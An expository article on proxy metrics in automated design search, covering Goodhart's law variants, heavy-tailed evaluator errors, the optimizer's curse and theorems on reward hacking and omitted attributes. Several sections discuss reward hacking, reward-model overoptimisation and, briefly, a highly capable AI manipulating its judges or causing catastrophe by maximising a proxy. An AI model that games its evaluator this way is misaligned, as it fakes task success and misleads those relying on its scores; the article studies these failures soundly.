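# Objectives and proxy metrics in fast automated design search

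## What an objective, a constraint and a proxy are, and what cheap evaluation changes

Design optimisation means writing a design problem as mathematics and having a computer search for the best solution. Engineers use it for wings, trusses and chip layouts, and chemists use it for molecules. Programmers now use it for programs, with a language model proposing the candidates.

A problem of this kind has variables, an objective and constraints. The variables, x, describe the alternatives: a thickness, an angle, the text of a program. The objective, f(x), is the quantity to minimise or maximise. The constraints are conditions that a design must meet to count as acceptable at all, whatever its score. Textbooks put the three together in a standard form:

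minimise f(x) subject to h(x) = 0, g(x) ≤ 0 and x ∈ X

Here h contains the conditions that must be met exactly, g contains the limits, and X covers any other restriction, such as requiring a whole number of bolts. Maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative.

The standard form does not include the true goal, which is what the people commissioning a design want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for the true goal, and in practice f is nearly always a proxy.

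Suppose an engineer is designing a steel bracket for a wall shelf, with a flat arm that sticks out 25 centimetres and carries 200 newtons (the weight of about 20 kilograms) at its tip. The true goal is a cheap shelf that stays up. Since steel costs money, the engineer uses mass as the proxy and adds the constraint that the bending stress may not exceed 100 megapascals. The variables are the arm's height h and width b. Beam theory gives the stress as 6FL/(bh²), where F is the load and L the length of the arm, while the mass is proportional to bh. So if the height doubles, the width can fall to a quarter, and the mass halves. An arm 20 millimetres high must be 7.5 millimetres wide and weighs 294 grams. At 40 millimetres high, it must be 1.9 millimetres wide and weighs 147 grams; at 80 millimetres, 0.47 millimetres and 74 grams. All three arms meet the constraint exactly, and a computer minimising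 mass will keep making the arm taller and thinner for as long as the problem allows. But the 80-millimetre arm is as thin as sheet metal, and by the usual formula for a narrow cantilever it buckles sideways under about 11 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre bottle of water.

The search correctly solved the problem as specified, which had no buckling constraint. The engineer can add one and run the search again, but has to think of buckling first. The same is true of rust, loose screws and a child hanging from the shelf.

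### Search effort

To compare brackets, a computer needs an evaluator, which is the program, simulation or model that computes a candidate's score. Search effort is how strongly the search selects on that score. One can measure it by the number of candidates compared, or by how far the results have moved from the starting distribution, which is the spread of designs the search would produce without selection.

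The simplest search, best-of-n, draws n candidates at random from the starting distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. The usual measure of how far the winner has moved from that distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times likelier the search makes a design than a single random draw would, averaged over the designs the search might return. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. OpenAI, which uses this measure when it optimises language models against a proxy, gives a simpler example in which a search draws until a candidate falls in a chosen subset. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the chance that a single draw falls there, so keeping only the top half of all designs gives 0.69 nats and keeping only the top hundredth gives 4.6.

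For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation replaces each candidate's score with its percentile rank u, a number between 0 and 1. For a random draw, every value of u is equally likely. The winner's rank lies below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the factor by which selection makes rank u more likely. The divergence is the average of this factor's logarithm, log n + (n − 1) log u, over the winners. Since log u averages −1/n over the winners, the formula follows. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same expression differently and shows that it is exact when the scores vary continuously, without ties or gaps, and each score belongs to a single candidate.

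Picking the best of four candidates gives 0.64 nats, the best of a hundred gives 3.6, and the best of a million gives only 12.8. Each tenfold increase in candidates adds about 2.3 nats. Picking the best of a hundred is about as selective as a filter that passes one design in 37, and picking the best of a million is about as selective as a filter that passes one in 368,000.

These figures can be too high. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is in general an upper bound, and give an example with two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad, where it can be far too high. However large n becomes, selection can at most double the probability of the good outcome, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The same happens with an evaluator that returns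 only pass or fail. If one candidate in a thousand passes, the divergence levels off at 6.9 nats. The formula is close when the same candidate is unlikely to turn up twice, as is normal with a large design space and a finely graded score.

Best-of-n is also a weak search method. OpenAI calculates that it would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats, roughly the point at which OpenAI's reinforcement learning on text summaries began to lower the true objective. The formula doesn't apply to searches that build each round of candidates from the last round's winners, because the distribution they sample from changes with each round.

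### What one evaluation costs

The number of candidates a project can compare depends on how long each evaluation takes, which varies enormously. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on program search for fields where real tests are expensive, lists the times below. The daily counts are calculated from those times, assuming evaluations run one at a time.

| Problem | One evaluation | Time | Per day |
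|---|---|---|---|
| Fast multiplication of 4×4 matrices | Check the scheme exactly and count its multiplications | 0.7 milliseconds | about 120 million |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (how many equal spheres can touch a central one) | Check the spacing of every pair among 593 points | 0.62 seconds | about 140,000 |
| Photonic cavity (a structure that traps light) | Run one full three-dimensional simulation | about 10 hours | 2 |
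| Network congestion control | Simulate 5 seconds of traffic among 6,144 machines | 11–27 hours | 1 or 2 |
| Fast-charging battery | Charge and discharge a physical cell 100 times | about 4 days | a quarter |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the differences in evaluation time. The two mathematical problems come from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, and their times are for checking a finished result. The other times are for tests at the scale of real use, and a battery designer can get a rough answer from a simulator much sooner. Still, the battery test takes about half a billion times as long as the matrix check. By the best-of-n formula, one day of matrix checks is enough for 17.6 nats, while a year of testing battery cells one at a time covers 91 cells, which is enough for 3.5 nats.

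The mathematical problems have a further advantage, which is that the check and the goal coincide. Someone who wants a correct scheme with fewer multiplications can read both facts straight off the evaluator. With batteries, the only way to anything like that speed is to replace the cell by something cheaper, either a simulation or a surrogate model, a cheap model that engineers fit to past results and use to predict the expensive evaluation. The speed comes from using a proxy. (Janus uses its cheap predictions only to decide which candidates get a real test.)

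When each test takes four days, a team tests only a few dozen designs, and the hard part is finding good ones. Most of the designs come from engineers who would never have drawn a half-millimetre bracket, and somebody looks at every result, so much of the true goal shapes the outcome without anyone stating it. When a search runs a hundred million tests a day, high scores are easy to find and nobody looks at the designs that score poorly. People then have to put whatever they want from the design into the objective or the constraints beforehand, or check for it afterwards.

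An evaluator that is adequate for a small search can fail in a large one, because the larger search is more likely to find its rare flaws. Suppose that one candidate in 100,000 triggers an error in the evaluator and scores higher than any design could without the error. A search over 100 candidates has about one chance in a thousand of including such a candidate. A search over a million has a probability above 99.99 per cent of including at least one, and it will return that design because it keeps the top score. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well through a gap in the objective or the evaluator without doing what its makers intended.

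Fast evaluation also helps with the new difficulty, because a badly stated problem can be corrected quickly. An engineer can run the search, notice the sheet-metal bracket, add buckling to the problem and run the search again. This works only while someone can see the fault in the result, which is easy with half a millimetre of steel and much harder with a protein or a long program. The old difficulty remains where only a physical test or a full simulation will do. Liu and colleagues regard real evaluation as the main bottleneck in such fields, since language models now produce candidates far faster than anyone can test them.

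### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The idea that a measure becomes unreliable when it is used as a target is older than automated design software and came from the study of people. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued, in versions that go back to 1969, that heavy use of a numerical indicator in public decisions corrupts both the indicator and the activity it tracks. In one of his examples, which is close to engineering, Soviet factories made the largest nails they could when their targets were set in tonnes and the smallest when their targets were set in number of items.

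Goodhart's law comes from a remark the British economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975 at a central-bank conference in Sydney. Central banks had begun to steer inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and each had picked the monetary measure with the steadiest past relationship to national income. Many of these relationships then broke down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart remarked that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A first-person account, reposted by a central-banking blog as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on only limited observation. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

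Strathern's sentence covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort them into four by mechanism.

Measurement error alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. The proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting the highest score also favors designs whose noise happened to raise their scores. Suppose a laboratory tests a thousand heat sinks once each, on a rig whose random error is as large as the real differences between the designs. If both are normally distributed, the winner's true lead over the average design is expected to be half its measured lead. Any inexact measure has this problem to some degree.

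In extremal Goodhart, the proxy is accurate for ordinary designs, but the search moves beyond them. The shelf bracket is an example, because bending stress predicts the strength of a stocky arm well, but buckling limits the strength of a thin one. Liu and colleagues trained a proxy on variants of green fluorescent protein close to the natural sequence, then ran a search on its predictions. As the candidates drifted away from the training data, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. Overoptimisation is this stage of a search, when the proxy is still rising but the true goal is falling.

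Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a proxy changes how the proxy relates to the goal. For example, if a developer uses a wind map to find the windiest ridge and fills it with turbines, the turbines slow the wind, and a map that may have been correct no longer is. It is not always clear which cases belong in this category. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives as its causal example a reward model (a model that predicts how people would rate an answer) that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better. But the search only selects among answers and doesn't intervene, so the example is regressional or extremal by Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions. The paper also says it expects the effect to look much like the regressional one in its data.

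Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. A supplier who knows which bench test the buyer uses can tune a pump to that test, and gains more by doing so the more the buyer relies on it. Campbell's nail factories are an example. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that the regressional variant hardly seems to be what the original law was about. That is probably right as history, but it matters less for automated design, because a program that sorts brackets by mass involves no second party and can still go wrong through noise or extremes.

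The search itself may produce the second party. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, argues that a rich enough search space is bound to contain some candidates that carry out adversarial strategies. It also suggests that the variants tend to appear in roughly this order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. It gives no measurements for this order, and a designer should not rely on it. The shelf bracket, for example, reached its extreme after two doublings of height, a search small enough to do by hand.

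## Theory: when selecting harder on a noisy score helps and when it stops helping

The simplest mathematical model of an imperfect proxy splits a design's score into its true value and an error:

M = G + ξ

G is how well a design serves the true goal, M is the evaluator's score, and the error ξ is the difference between them. The search keeps the candidates with the highest M. Whether G rises with M depends mainly on how common very large errors are and whether they occur in good designs or bad ones.

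### Normal errors

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average design then has a true value of 0. The variances add up to 2, so M has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws of M is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, a score of 3.55. Since G and ξ have the same distribution, each contributes half of that on average, so the winner's expected true value is 1.77. The highest of a million draws is on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, with an expected score of 6.88 and an expected true value of 3.44.

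So the score overstates the winner's true quality by more in the larger search (3.44 instead of 1.77), but the larger search's winner is also nearly twice as good.

If the two spreads differ, the winner's expected true value is a fixed share of its score, Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ)), which equals the square of the correlation between G and M. The winner's score grows roughly as √(2 ln n), so each further gain takes many more candidates, but the share stays the same. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) derives the same split and calls the remainder "pure gaming", though in this model the remainder is only luck.

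The correlation between score and true value falls as the search becomes more selective. It is 0.71 across all designs, 0.30 within the top hundredth and 0.19 within the top millionth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that it goes to zero in the limit, though extremely slowly. The finalists all have nearly the same score, so the score can explain little of the difference in their true values. The low correlation does not make the score worthless, because the finalists' average true value is still higher than it would be in a less selective search.

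### The optimizer's curse

In decision analysis, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty options, it averages about 2.

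Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but by less than the 2006 paper reported. For true values one standard deviation apart, the paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22 because of an error in its simulation. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) raises this to 0.54. The option with the highest estimate is still the best one 73 per cent of the time.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about the true value. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution describing how the true values are probably spread, based on what is known before measurement. The analyst then combines the prior with the estimates using Bayes' rule and ranks the options by the resulting averages. In the standard normal case, this halves every score, so 3.55 becomes 1.77 and the expected disappointment disappears. Neyman works through the same arithmetic for 2,000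 interventions, each tested in one noisy trial, in *How much do you believe your results?* (2023).

Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the search returns the same design with a more realistic score. The correction changes the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online summary of the paper, gives an example with ten boxes of coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many it holds. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than the box labeled 50 holds.

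Suppose the chooser expected a box to hold about 45 coins, give or take 5. If the errors are roughly normal, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate of 60 to about 49, and the chooser correctly picks the exact box. But with a prior of 45, give or take 10, the estimate only falls to about 54, and the chooser still picks the wrong box. Several readers of the summary objected that the method is only as good as the prior.

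A team that has run many similar tests can use them to estimate the prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does this for collections of experiments, adjusting each result by a different amount. Differences in reliability matter a lot in design search because evaluators are usually most reliable for designs similar to those engineers already know. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 result by Denrell and Liu that if reliability varies enough between options, the top scorer is predictably the wrong choice.

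### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Heavy-tailed distributions, such as power laws, produce many more extreme values than a normal distribution, which produces very few.

In this example, G is the same as before, but the error follows a power law. It is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x³. The average error is 1.5 for every design, so it doesn't affect the ranking. This proxy is better by ordinary standards, because the variance of the error is 0.75 instead of 1 and the correlation between score and true value is 0.76 instead of 0.71. The table gives the average true value of the designs a search keeps.

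| Designs kept | Normal error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Top hundredth | 1.88 | 0.74 |
| Top thousandth | 2.38 | 0.31 |
| Top millionth | 3.50 | 0.03 |

The two proxies are about equally useful for selecting the top tenth of designs. With stricter selection, one continues to improve the selected designs, but with the other, nearly all of the earlier improvement disappears.

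The reason is that a higher G improves a design's chance of selection far more under normal errors than under the power law. Suppose the search keeps only scores above 10. A design with G = 0 needs an error above 10 to pass, while a design with G = 1 needs an error above 9. If errors are normal, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so nearly every design that passes has a high G. Under the power law it is only 37 per cent more likely, and when the threshold is 100, the design with G = 1 is only 3 per cent more likely to pass. The designs that pass are then almost a random sample of all designs, except that each has an enormous error.

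This also changes the Bayesian correction. With the power-law error, a design that scores 4 has an expected true value of about 1.4, while one that scores 10 has an expected true value of only about 0.4. A sensible chooser would therefore prefer the design that scores 4, even though the errors of all designs come from the same distribution. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) states that, in general, when a total is the sum of two parts, the estimate of the thinner-tailed part first rises with the total and then falls.

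*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two general results for independent errors. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of the selected designs returns to the average of all designs as the threshold rises. If the tail of the error falls faster than every exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected designs grows without limit, even when good designs are much rarer than large errors.

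Limiting search effort, as measured by KL divergence from the starting distribution, doesn't necessarily protect against heavy tails. Suppose the error again follows the power law, and a search leaves the starting distribution alone except that once in 100,000 draws it returns a design with an error above a million. This raises the average score by at least 10 but hardly changes the true value. The KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two random designs. Kwa and colleagues prove that such low-divergence shortcuts exist for every heavy-tailed score but not for light-tailed scores. They don't show that a training process would find one, and think it more likely that the divergence would grow along with the score.

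They call this return to average "catastrophic Goodhart". A commenter on an earlier online version of their paper, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, objected that a search that ends where it began has wasted effort but done no harm. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a model losing an old skill while learning a new one. The commenter is right about the mathematics, because with independent errors, selecting on the score can't push the average true value below the average of all designs.

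### Weak, strong and benign regimes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several cases in which the error is independent of the true value. When true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, the average true value of the selected designs rises as selection gets harder, then levels off, at 0.9 if the average error is 0.1. When the errors follow a power law instead, the average rises, then drops sharply towards 0.5, its value without selection. During the drop, score and true value are negatively correlated among the top scorers. This happens because a poor design needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, and with a power law, the larger the error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot.

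If both the goal and the error follow power laws, the effect of selecting harder depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal does, the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the top scorers approaches 1 as selection gets harder. If the error does, selecting harder can backfire, though sometimes only when selection is extreme. In one example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed, where the error is 256 times smaller than the variation in the goal, this happens only when the search keeps about one design in four million.

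They also derive a rule of thumb from the power-law case that keeping less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the designs can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is a poor general guide. For the power-law proxy in the table, it would mean keeping at least 87 per cent of the designs, although the average true value keeps rising until only about the top tenth remain. With normal errors, there is no such limit.

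They leave one case open, in which the error is log-normal (its logarithm is normal) and the goal is bounded. Numerical calculations suggest that the true value then rises, falls and rises again. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues also covers this case and implies that the second rise can't last.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. It defines four regimes by what happens as selection gets harder without limit.

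| Regime | What happens as selection gets harder | A case where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum | Independent power laws, heavier tail on the goal |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum | Normal goal and normal error |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Bounded goal, independent exponential error |
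| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed errors that are largest for the worst designs |

The 2025 paper's labels do not match those of the 2024 paper, which calls a proxy weak when the correlation vanishes and strong when it turns negative. The normal case is "very weak" in the 2024 paper and benign in the 2025 paper. A power-law error on a bounded goal is strong under the 2024 definition, because the goal's value falls from its peak, but weak under the 2025 formal definition, because the value falls only to the average.

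For goals and errors that are jointly normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average true value of designs scoring above a high threshold m is about

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. They assume that a is larger than b, which is more than the result needs. The numerator, a + c, is the covariance between goal and proxy. If it is positive, as it must be for anyone to have chosen the proxy on the evidence, harder selection keeps helping. If it is negative, the proxy misleads from the start. A jointly normal proxy never begins well and then turns.

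In their example of the strong regime, the goal is exponentially distributed, with zero as its worst value, and the errors follow a power law and grow as the goal approaches zero. Selecting for a high score then amounts to selecting for large errors, and so for nearly worthless designs. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because here a lighter tail means that a design must be even worse to have an error of a given size. So when errors depend on the design, tail weight alone isn't enough to rank proxies by how dangerous they are.

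El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more extreme example where the average true value goes to minus infinity even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. The errors differ only in the shape of their tail, which is heaviest for the worst designs.

Harder selection can stop helping even when errors are not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the evaluator adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of designs within one standard deviation of the average, and scores all others exactly. The very highest scores then go to middling designs that were lucky, because an excellent design scores only its true value. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value returns to 0 in the limit. The limit should be 1, the upper edge of the noisy group, because within that group a higher true value still makes a high score easier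 to reach. Even so, the true value stops rising, whereas it would have grown without limit if errors were the same size on every design.

With a small change to this example, selecting harder makes the chosen designs worse. Let the noisy designs be those with true values between one and two standard deviations below average. Designs scoring above 2 then have an average true value of 1.6, but the average falls to 0.5 for those scoring above 3 and −1.0 for those scoring above 4. A simulator that is accurate for sound structures and erratic for flimsy ones would produce this pattern.

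### Whether every proxy fails under pressure

In this model, with independent light-tailed errors, the proxy overstates how good the selected design is but never stops being useful. Strathern's sentence that a measure ceases to be good once it becomes a target is therefore false here if taken literally. Wentworth, in *Constructing Goodhart*, observes that it is surprisingly hard to build a model in which optimising a nearly correct measure is worse than not optimising at all. Adding unrelated noise of constant size to the goal does not produce such a model, because the design with the highest score still tends to be good as well as lucky.

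Wentworth instead explains the harm by trade-offs. A nail factory that starts with a randomly chosen mould that is far too large can make more nails and make each one more useful. Real factories have usually already made the improvements that require no trade-off, so a manager who demands still more nails gets smaller or weaker ones. Even then, the first changes may help if the factory was making too few nails. Trade-offs explain where dependent errors come from better than any assumption about tails does, because the changes that raise the score also lower something the score leaves out.

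In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) defend a version of the popular claim for general-purpose AI systems. They argue that human preferences are too vague to write down completely, so a training objective always leaves some error. That error can grow in any of the many directions the objective leaves open, and nobody can measure its tail, because that would require a formula for the goal. They conclude that the strong regime is "a plausible default", that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that developers should therefore limit optimisation on principle.

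The argument supports caution better than it supports the default. If we don't know the tails, we don't know which regime we are in, and the existing theorems don't establish how often real errors are of the dangerous kind. People can also measure a goal without a formula for it, by judging or testing a finished design, even if they couldn't say beforehand what they wanted. This helps less with an AI system whose failures might be irreversible or too subtle for its judges to notice, which is the case Maier and colleagues have in mind.

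*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a different argument to show that outcomes again improve and then worsen as an agent maximising a proxy becomes more capable. Under its assumptions, it proves that a suitable proxy improves on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, but that a sufficiently capable agent will bring about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal.

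The reassuring theorems assume that a proxy's error is independent of true quality, and this assumption is the weakest part of the model. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of an expert whose opinion is a good proxy for the quality of ordinary written proposals but may be worthless for one written with superhuman skill at manipulation. Such an error is tied to a particular kind of design and is little like random noise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a position between the two camps, holding that such mechanisms don't imply that every proxy becomes harmful, but that a proxy needs testing under the selection it will guide.

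### What one would have to measure

Whether selecting harder on a proxy helps depends on how the average true value of designs changes as their score rises. The way to estimate this is to concentrate direct measurements on high-scoring designs. The overall correlation between proxy and goal, which people usually report, can't show whether harder selection will help. In the table above, the proxy with the higher correlation was the one that failed.

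For the two proxies in the table, sixty true measurements would be enough: twenty designs drawn at random from each of the top tenth, the top hundredth and the top thousandth. Each average would be uncertain by 0.2 or 0.3, and the expected values for the top thousandth are 2.38 and 0.31. Sixty designs drawn at random from the whole population would probably include none from the top thousandth. But the test doesn't cover levels beyond those it samples, and a search over a million candidates returns a design from far beyond them.

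Predicting the effect of even harder selection requires knowing the tail of the error and how the error relates to the goal, and both are hard to measure. An error that affects one design in a million will not show up in a few hundred true measurements. The tail of the score is much easier to study, since a fast evaluator can produce millions of scores. Kwa and colleagues studied the scores of reward models, which appeared mostly light-tailed, and they regard a light-tailed score as a strong indication of light-tailed error. A light-tailed score could hide a heavy-tailed error only if heavy tails in the goal and the error cancelled each other, which they consider unusual.

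El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that this happens in practice. If the evaluator gives ordinary scores to a few disastrous designs, the errors on those designs are as large as the disasters, but the scores look harmless. Such errors alone would not mislead a search for the highest score, but they show that the error can be badly behaved even when the score is well behaved. Checking for this requires measuring the true value of bad designs as well as good ones, to see whether the errors are larger among the bad ones.

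All of these measurements describe one distribution of candidates. If a search breeds each round from the last round's winners, a tail estimated at the start may not apply after a few rounds. The true measurements then have to continue during the search, on its current designs.

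## Theory: what happens to the qualities an objective leaves out

Suppose a phone's designers have 10 cubic centimetres of spare space to divide between extra battery and a better loudspeaker. If the battery gets *a* and the loudspeaker gets *b*, then *a* + *b* ≤ 10. Buyers want both, but each extra cubic centimetre given to either adds less value than the one before, so we model the true value as √*a* + √*b*. The proxy measures only the battery's share, *a*.

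The current design gives the battery and the loudspeaker 4 units of space each and leaves 2 empty. A search that enlarges the battery step by step fills the empty space first. After that, the battery can grow only if the loudspeaker shrinks.

| Battery, loudspeaker | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6, 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 8, 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9, 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10, 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

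The true value comes within about 0.02 of its maximum of 4.47 at (5, 5), then falls well below its starting level. Taking the last cubic centimetre from the loudspeaker lowers the true value by 0.84, almost twice as much as taking the previous three combined.

The harm here comes from a trade-off, as in Wentworth's nail factory. Noise and its tails don't contribute, because the evaluator measures battery volume perfectly. The harm also depends on diminishing returns. If the true value were a + b, then (6, 4) and (10, 0) would both be worth 10, and the swap would do no harm. It depends on the starting point too. From (1, 1), worth 2.00, the same search also ends at 3.16, which is an improvement.

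### The theorem on omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value L attributes of the world and prefer more of each. Each attribute has a minimum level, and a shared constraint limits how high they can all be at once. The proxy increases with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one.

Their first theorem is that every omitted attribute is at its lowest level in any final state the search settles on. To prove this, they suppose that an omitted attribute is above its minimum. The search could then lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the search cannot have finished. They point out that the final state need not be bad, because the lowest level may be tolerable.

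According to the second theorem, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the true value down to or below any given level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every level of value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are the usual reason, since each further gain in the proxy's attributes adds less value while further losses in other attributes do more harm.

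The phone meets only part of this condition. A loudspeaker's size can't fall below zero, so the loss stops at 3.16. Pollution and debt can keep growing, so they are closer to what the theorem describes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. With only revenue and engagement in the proxy, the true value in their simulation first rises, then levels off and falls below its starting level. They attribute this to the second theorem, but the example doesn't quite fit it. Because the constraint uses squares, pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. If the proxy is the plain sum of revenue and engagement, the search stops with those two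 at 7.07 and the others at zero, a total of 14.1. That is worse than a start at (2, 2, 6, 6), worth 16, but better than a start at (1, 1, 5, 5), worth 12.

Two changes to the model remove the damage. The first is to hold the omitted attributes at their present levels, which requires someone to know which attributes those are. In the phone example, this means adding the constraint b = 4. The search then stops at (6, 4), and every gain in the proxy is a real gain.

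The other is to change the proxy during the search. At (6, 4), extra space adds value at a rate of 0.25 per cubic centimetre in the loudspeaker and 0.20 in the battery, so the designers can switch the proxy to loudspeaker volume and stop at (5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly switching the proxy to whichever attribute people currently value most at the margin keeps increasing the true value until the marginal values are equal. The search must move slowly between updates and waste nothing it takes from the omitted attributes. Without the rule against waste, the best worst-case policy is to switch the machine off at once. The people in charge must also know how much they value each attribute at the margin, including those the proxy omits.

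### The multitask model in economics

Economists studied the same problem thirty years earlier in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why firms pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. In the standard theory, the employer weighs the extra effort a bonus produces against the risk it puts on the worker. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that most workers have several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for one task then draws effort away from the others.

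Suppose a teacher divides the working day between preparing pupils for tests and developing their creativity, and the value to the pupils is √a + √b, where a and b are now the hours spent on each task. On a salary, the teacher has no financial reason to favour either task and willingly spends four hours on each, as the school asks, which is worth 4.00. With a bonus for test scores, the teacher works ten hours, two more than before, but spends them all on test preparation, which is worth only 3.16.

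The model implies that incentives should be weak or the job should be split. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives an example of splitting, in which one teacher is paid bonuses for mathematics scores and another a salary. Splitting the job would not help with the phone, because its battery and loudspeaker share one case. The nearest equivalent to a weak incentive is a weak search, which stops early or stays close to the starting distribution. A teacher may ignore a tiny bonus, but dividing every design's score by a hundred leaves the ranking unchanged, so the search returns the same phone.

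### Why unhackable proxies are rare

Some omissions are harmless, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask which ones. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards which action to take in each situation. A rule for choosing actions is a policy. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

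J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is the expected proxy reward and J₂ the expected true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and an increase in the proxy can never mean a decrease in the true reward. A tie on either side doesn't count as a reversal.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Ignoring differences in the rooms' value can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, it is worth more than the other two rooms together, but the proxy scores those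 two rooms higher. Roughly, a proxy can leave details out as long as the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail it includes.

Even the safe proxies fail if the robot can act at random. For example, the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom gives 0 to a robot that always cleans the kitchen and 0.1 to one that cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing. Their true values are 1 and 0.1. In general, when a proxy gives two policies the same value but their true values differ, a small change in probabilities can make the proxy rank them in the wrong order.

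Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include all small changes of this kind around even one policy, the only unhackable proxies are constants and those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. The result still holds for the set of policies that score close to the maximum and for the set of nearly deterministic policies.

For any finite list of policies, there is a non-constant unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses some preference. Before any preference reverses, two policies must tie, and the changed reward at that point is an unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from this theorem to exclude a degenerate case where all the policies lie on a single line.

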